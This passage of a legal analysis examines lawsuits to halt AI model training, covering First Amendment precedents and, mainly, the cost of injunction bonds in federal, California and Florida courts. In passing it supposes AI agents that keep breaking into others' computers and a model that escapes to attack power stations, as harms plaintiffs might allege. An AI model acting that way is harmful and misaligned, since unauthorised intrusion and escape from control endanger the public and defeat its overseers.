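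*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) may be a plaintiff's strongest precedent. New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop as a nuisance because customers were having sex and soliciting prostitutes on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, since the law was aimed at the prostitution and had nothing to do with books. If a developer's agents keep breaking into other people's computers, an order to stop training them looks much like an order to close that shop.

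The developer's best reply is that stopping training also stops all the speech the model would later have produced. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, even though buying ink expresses nothing. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* adds that developers express themselves when they select training data and tune a model to give the answers they want. That argument is fairly strong for a company shaping a chatbot's opinions and much weaker for one training an agent to operate computers.

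The First Amendment analysis also depends on which danger the plaintiff alleges. The harm would come from information if she fears that a model will explain to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, but not if she fears that it will escape and attack power stations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied close scrutiny to a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to use international law, because the ban depended on what the teachers said. The Court still upheld the ban, but it relied heavily on the judgment of Congress and the State Department about the danger, and a private plaintiff would have no similar judgment to rely on.

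*Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994) requires even an order unrelated to the content of speech to burden no more speech than necessary. This favours a limit on computing power over a ban on all new models, because a limit would let the company keep improving its ordinary products.

Some of Florida's milder requests are harder to defend than its request to ban development. Stopping ChatGPT from using first-person language would regulate its words directly. WPTV reports that the state also wants OpenAI to warn users of ChatGPT's risks each time they log in. Courts usually allow compelled warnings only if they are factual and uncontroversial, and the parties disagree about how dangerous ChatGPT is.

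The approval requirement would be vulnerable under the First Amendment if a judge decided that training is speech, because it would then resemble a licence to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required a censor's permission to show a film. The Court said a censor must decide quickly and must go to court himself if he wants to forbid a film. To guard against such a challenge, the judge would have to add a deadline for the approver's decision, a written standard and quick review by her court.

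## The injunction bond

The injunction bond compensates the defendant if the order was a mistake. For a plaintiff who wants to halt a frontier developer, the bond could cost far more than the rest of the lawsuit unless the judge reduces or waives it.

### How the bond works

Under Rule 65(c), reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, a federal court may issue a restraining order or preliminary injunction only if the applicant gives security "in an amount that the court considers proper". The security covers the costs and damages of a party wrongfully enjoined. The rule exempts only the United States, its officers and its agencies. The Federal Trade Commission could therefore get an injunction against a developer without posting security, while Florida would have to ask a federal judge to set a low amount.

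In *Nintendo v. Lewis Galoob Toys* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant has been wrongfully enjoined if it had the right all along to do what the order forbade. The test is whether the conduct was lawful, so if a judge halted a training run and later found that no law prohibited it, the developer could claim on the bond even if the trial had shown that the model was dangerous.

Plaintiffs usually buy the bond from a surety, a company that promises to pay if the plaintiff doesn't. The defendant can collect from the surety by filing a motion in the same case. A plaintiff can also deposit cash with the court, as an environmental group did in *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service* (Posner, 2010). The group had won an order that stopped logging in a Wisconsin forest for a year, and the trial judge required $10,000 in security. When the group later lost the case,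 it asked the Seventh Circuit to cancel the bond.

The highest bid for the timber was only $55,000, so the group argued that $10,000 was far too high an estimate of what a year's delay would cost the Forest Service. Judge Posner upheld the amount. He reasoned that a bond covers possible losses as well as certain ones, and the next auction might bring a lower price. He also repeated his court's advice to trial judges to "err on the high side". A defendant has to prove its actual loss before it collects anything, even when the bond is too large, but it can never recover losses that exceed the bond.

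### Why the defendant usually can't collect more

The Supreme Court stated in a footnote to *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction "has no action for damages in the absence of a bond". The remark was not necessary to the decision, which concerned a labour dispute, but lower courts follow it. The Ninth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc* (1976).

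The bond also normally caps the recovery, as Posner held in *Coyne-Delany Co. v. Capital Development Board* (1983). Coyne-Delany's toilet flush valves had malfunctioned in an Illinois prison. When the state specified a rival's valves for the next phase of the work, the company won an order that stopped the project. The state asked for a $50,000 bond, but the judge set it at $5,000 because he expected the order to last about a week. It lasted, in one form or another, for over nine months. By the time an appeals court reversed it, the lowest bid for the work had expired, and the new lowest bid was $56,000 higher.

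The trial judge then refused to award the state anything because Coyne-Delany had sued in good faith. Posner sent the case back, holding that a wrongly enjoined defendant should normally collect on the bond and that the plaintiff's good faith isn't enough reason to deny recovery. A judge may still consider how much the plaintiff can afford, whether the defendant tried to limit its losses, and whether the law changed after the order. Some other appeals courts had left the decision almost entirely to the trial judge.

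Even so, the state could not recover more than $5,000. Because American courts don't usually make the loser pay the winner's lawyers, Posner thought it would be incongruous to make a losing plaintiff pay unlimited damages. A cap lets the plaintiff know, once the judge sets the bond, how much she could lose at most, and she can drop the request if it is too much. Posner left open whether a defendant could recover more from a plaintiff who had acted in bad faith.

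The amount therefore matters more to an AI developer than almost anything else about the bond. If the judge sets the bond at $1,000 and the injunction costs the developer $5 billion, the developer recovers only $1,000.

### When judges waive or reduce the bond

Posner thought courts could reasonably excuse a plaintiff from posting full security when the order is unlikely to cost the defendant anything, or when the plaintiff cannot afford a full bond and may desperately need the order. In the second case, the judge weighs the plaintiff's need against the defendant's risk. He rejected a general exemption for nonprofits because the losses from a mistaken order fall on someone who did nothing wrong. He also mocked a $1 bond, which would cost more to administer than it could pay out.

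The Ninth Circuit is more generous to groups that sue in the public interest. In *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Brinegar* (1975), an environmental group and 13 residents wanted to stop construction at San Francisco's airport until the government studied its effects. The trial judge set a bond of $4.5 million to cover the city's higher building costs and lost rent. The appeals court cut it to $1,000, partly because Congress had accepted some loss of efficiency when it passed the National Environmental Policy Act, and partly because the plaintiffs were private citizens with little money suing a government. The court distinguished an earlier case in which California, which could afford a large bond, had to post $3.5 million to stop private developers.

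The Ninth Circuit's *Save Our Sonoran, Inc. v. Flowers* (2005) involved a private company, as a suit against an AI developer would, although NEPA would not apply to the developer. A citizens' group won an order stopping the construction of 794 homes in the Arizona desert, on land that had sold for $38.5 million. Both sides appealed the $50,000 bond. The company argued that a bond must approximate the defendant's actual damages, and the group argued that it should pay only a nominal amount. The court upheld the bond. It confirmed that trial judges may waive security or make it nominal when a larger sum would effectively keep people out of court, but the group had offered no evidence that $50,000 would cause it hardship. A nonprofit that wants a small bond from a federal court in California should therefore bring its financial records to the hearing.

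Other circuits fall in between. *Preserving Preliminary Relief* (Robertson 2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit treats security as mandatory but allows a nominal amount in some cases. The Fifth Circuit lets a judge require no security. In the Tenth Circuit, a judge may waive the bond, but only after considering whether to require one.

With this much discretion, courts set very uneven bonds. *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* (Overley, 2025) cites a study of two groups of retirees who sued over benefit cuts in the 1990s. One group had to post $250 and the other $7 million.

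### The White House memorandum of March 2025

On 6 March 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to demand security whenever plaintiffs sought injunctions against the government. The amount was to equal what a mistaken order might cost the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Supporters had been open about the policy's purpose. Daniel Huff, a legal adviser in Trump's first administration, said in a training video for Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, that activists "can't post a $100 million bond".

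By the end of that month Overley had found nearly 20 such requests among roughly 140 lawsuits. The government asked for a $32 million bond from nonprofits fighting cuts to legal help for immigrants, about a full year's budget for the programmes. In a case about refugee admissions, it mentioned nearly $4 billion in funding and suggested that a narrower order would need a smaller bond.

Judges almost always refused. The judge in the refugee case required no security, and another set a bond of $100 for each of the 19 states that had challenged the firing of federal workers. Judge Loren AliKhan, who blocked a freeze on federal spending, wrote that it would "defy logic" to hold the plaintiffs responsible for losses on that scale when the government was accused of unlawfully withholding trillions of dollars.

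The lack of a bond can still hurt a plaintiff on appeal. Judge Myong Joun required no bond when he ordered the government to keep paying grants for teacher training. In April 2025 the Supreme Court suspended his order by five votes to four. The majority thought the government was unlikely to get the money back if it won, and noted that Joun had declined to impose a bond. A developer appealing an injunction issued without a bond could similarly argue that it could not recover its losses.

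In *Fearing Losses in Court, Trump Administration Memo Aims to Deter Legal Attacks*, Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing the five developers, called the memorandum an attempt to "scare people away" from the courts. The memorandum does not apply to lawsuits against private companies, but developers can ask for a bond without it. They have a better claim to one than the government does, because Rule 65(c) fits commercial losses well. Robertson, who wants judges to keep bonds low in constitutional cases, accepts that they make sense in disputes between businesses.

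### California and Florida

The nonprofits sued in state court, where they avoid the federal rules on standing but may face a stricter rule on bonds. Under section 529 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge who grants an injunction must require the plaintiff to post a bond for a specified amount. The defendant has five days after receiving the injunction to object that the bond is too small. If the judge agrees and the plaintiff doesn't increase it in time, the judge must dissolve the injunction.

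In *ABBA Rubber Co. v. Seaquist* (1991), a trade secrets case, a California appeals court rejected a $1,000 bond because the trial judge had not estimated the losses that the order might foreseeably cause. Public entities, including the attorney general, are exempt from the bond requirement, but nonprofits are not. Another section lets a judge waive the bond for a plaintiff who is indigent and cannot find a surety, but the judge must consider the harm that a waiver might do to the defendant. It is unclear whether a nonprofit with several million dollars would count as indigent if it could not afford a bond of several billion.

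Florida's Rule 1.610 also requires a bond, but when the state or one of its officers seeks the injunction, the judge may waive it "having due regard for the public interest". If she did, Uthmeier could obtain an order against OpenAI without risking any public money. OpenAI would ask her to require a bond, since taxpayers can afford one and OpenAI would otherwise have no way to recover its losses.

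The Florida rule also exempts injunctions issued solely to prevent physical injury to or abuse of a person. The exemption's obvious use is to protect someone from a violent relative, but a Florida resident who sued for fear that an AI system would kill her could argue that it covers her too. A judge might answer that an order stopping a company's research does much more than prevent an injury.

### A bond for a three-month halt

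Suppose a judge halts one developer's training for three months, the developer says this will cost $5 billion, and the judge requires a bond for the full amount. If a surety charges 1 percent a year, the premium is:

0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million a year

The three-month length of the halt probably won't save the plaintiff money, because the bond has to stay in force until the court decides whether the order was wrongful. If that takes eighteen months, the premium comes to $75 million. The 1 percent rate may also be too low. In the Wisconsin logging case, Posner cited a price of about $300 for a $10,000 bond, which is 3 percent.

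One of the plaintiffs in that case, an environmental law centre, had annual revenue of about $7 million. The premium would exceed ten years of revenue for a nonprofit of that size. The table compares the assumed bond with bonds in decided cases, using the same 1 percent rate for all.

| Dispute | Who posted the bond | Bond | Premium for a year at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco airport, 1975 | Environmental group and residents | $1,000 | $10 |
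| Arizona housing development, 2005 | Citizens' group | $50,000 | $500 |
| Nintendo against Galoob, 1990 | Nintendo | $15 million | $150,000 |
| Apple against Samsung, 2012 | Apple | $95.6 million | $956,000 |
| Assumed three-month AI halt | Nonprofit | $5 billion | $50 million |

The two technology cases show how injunction bonds are supposed to work. Nintendo stopped Galoob from selling a device that let players cheat at Nintendo games, then lost at trial and forfeited its entire $15 million bond. Apple posted a bond to block sales of a Samsung phone, and an appeals court reversed the order a few months later. Both plaintiffs were large companies protecting their profits, so they could judge whether the order was worth the risk. A nonprofit trying to prevent a catastrophe has no profits from the order to offset the cost of a bond.

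The premium is not even the main obstacle. A surety can charge as little as 1 percent because it expects the plaintiff to repay whatever it has to pay out. If there is a 40 percent chance that the order turns out to be wrongful, and the developer can prove its whole loss, the surety's expected payout is:

0.4 × $5 billion = $2 billion

No surety would accept that risk for $75 million from a group that could not repay its losses. A surety would demand collateral, probably for most or all of the $5 billion. In 2024, Donald Trump's lawyers told a New York court that about 30 sureties had turned him down for a $464 million appeal bond, less than a tenth the size of this one.

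A developer might not be able to prove its $5 billion loss. It would have to show what it would have earned from an unfinished model, and its rivals might have taken some of those sales anyway. The judge could set a lower bond because of this uncertainty. But even $500 million would be far more than most nonprofits could afford, and a wealthy donor who provided the money would risk losing all of it to the developer.

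### Closed courts or free lawsuits

The argument against a full bond is that it would restrict suits over public dangers to people with billions of dollars. Judge Ralph Body raised a similar concern in *Powelton Civic Home Owners Association v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1968), when the government wanted a $20 million bond from residents who opposed an urban renewal project. He refused to use Rule 65(c) to create "virtually insuperable financial barriers" to judicial review. A bond based on the defendant's losses also gives the largest companies the most protection, because an order against them costs the most. A plaintiff who wrongly stops a developer must pay for the delay, but the developer posts nothing to compensate the people its model harms if the judge wrongly denies the injunction.

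The argument for a substantial bond is that without one, a plaintiff could cost a company $5 billion while risking only her own legal fees. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *National Kidney Patients Association v. Sullivan* (1992) that a bond is meant partly to make plaintiffs consider the damage they may do by pressing a claim they might lose. That seems especially important when the feared harm is so large that even a very small probability of it could seem to justify a lawsuit. A developer's rival might also pay for a nonprofit's suit, and would gain from an injunction whether or not the danger was real.

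Some judges reply that a plaintiff who has shown likely success is unlikely to have won the order by mistake. A federal judge in Maryland gave this reason for requiring no bond in a 2025 case about hospital funding. Robertson points out that nearly every plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction has shown likely success, so this reasoning would make bonds very rare. It also leaves out the size of the loss. If the plaintiff has a 40 percent chance of losing the case, the developer's expected loss from the injunction is $2 billion on the assumed figures.

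Waiving a bond the plaintiff cannot afford also makes the injunction much harder to win, because all $5 billion then counts against her in the balance of equities.

She can partly avoid that choice by asking for less. An order to give 30 days' notice before releasing a model's weights might cost the developer very little, and even Posner would waive the bond if the order posed no danger of loss. The same is true of an order that holds a developer to a pause it has already announced, for as long as it had planned to pause. A developer that demanded billions of dollars in security against such an order would have to explain how it could lose so much by doing what it had already decided to do.
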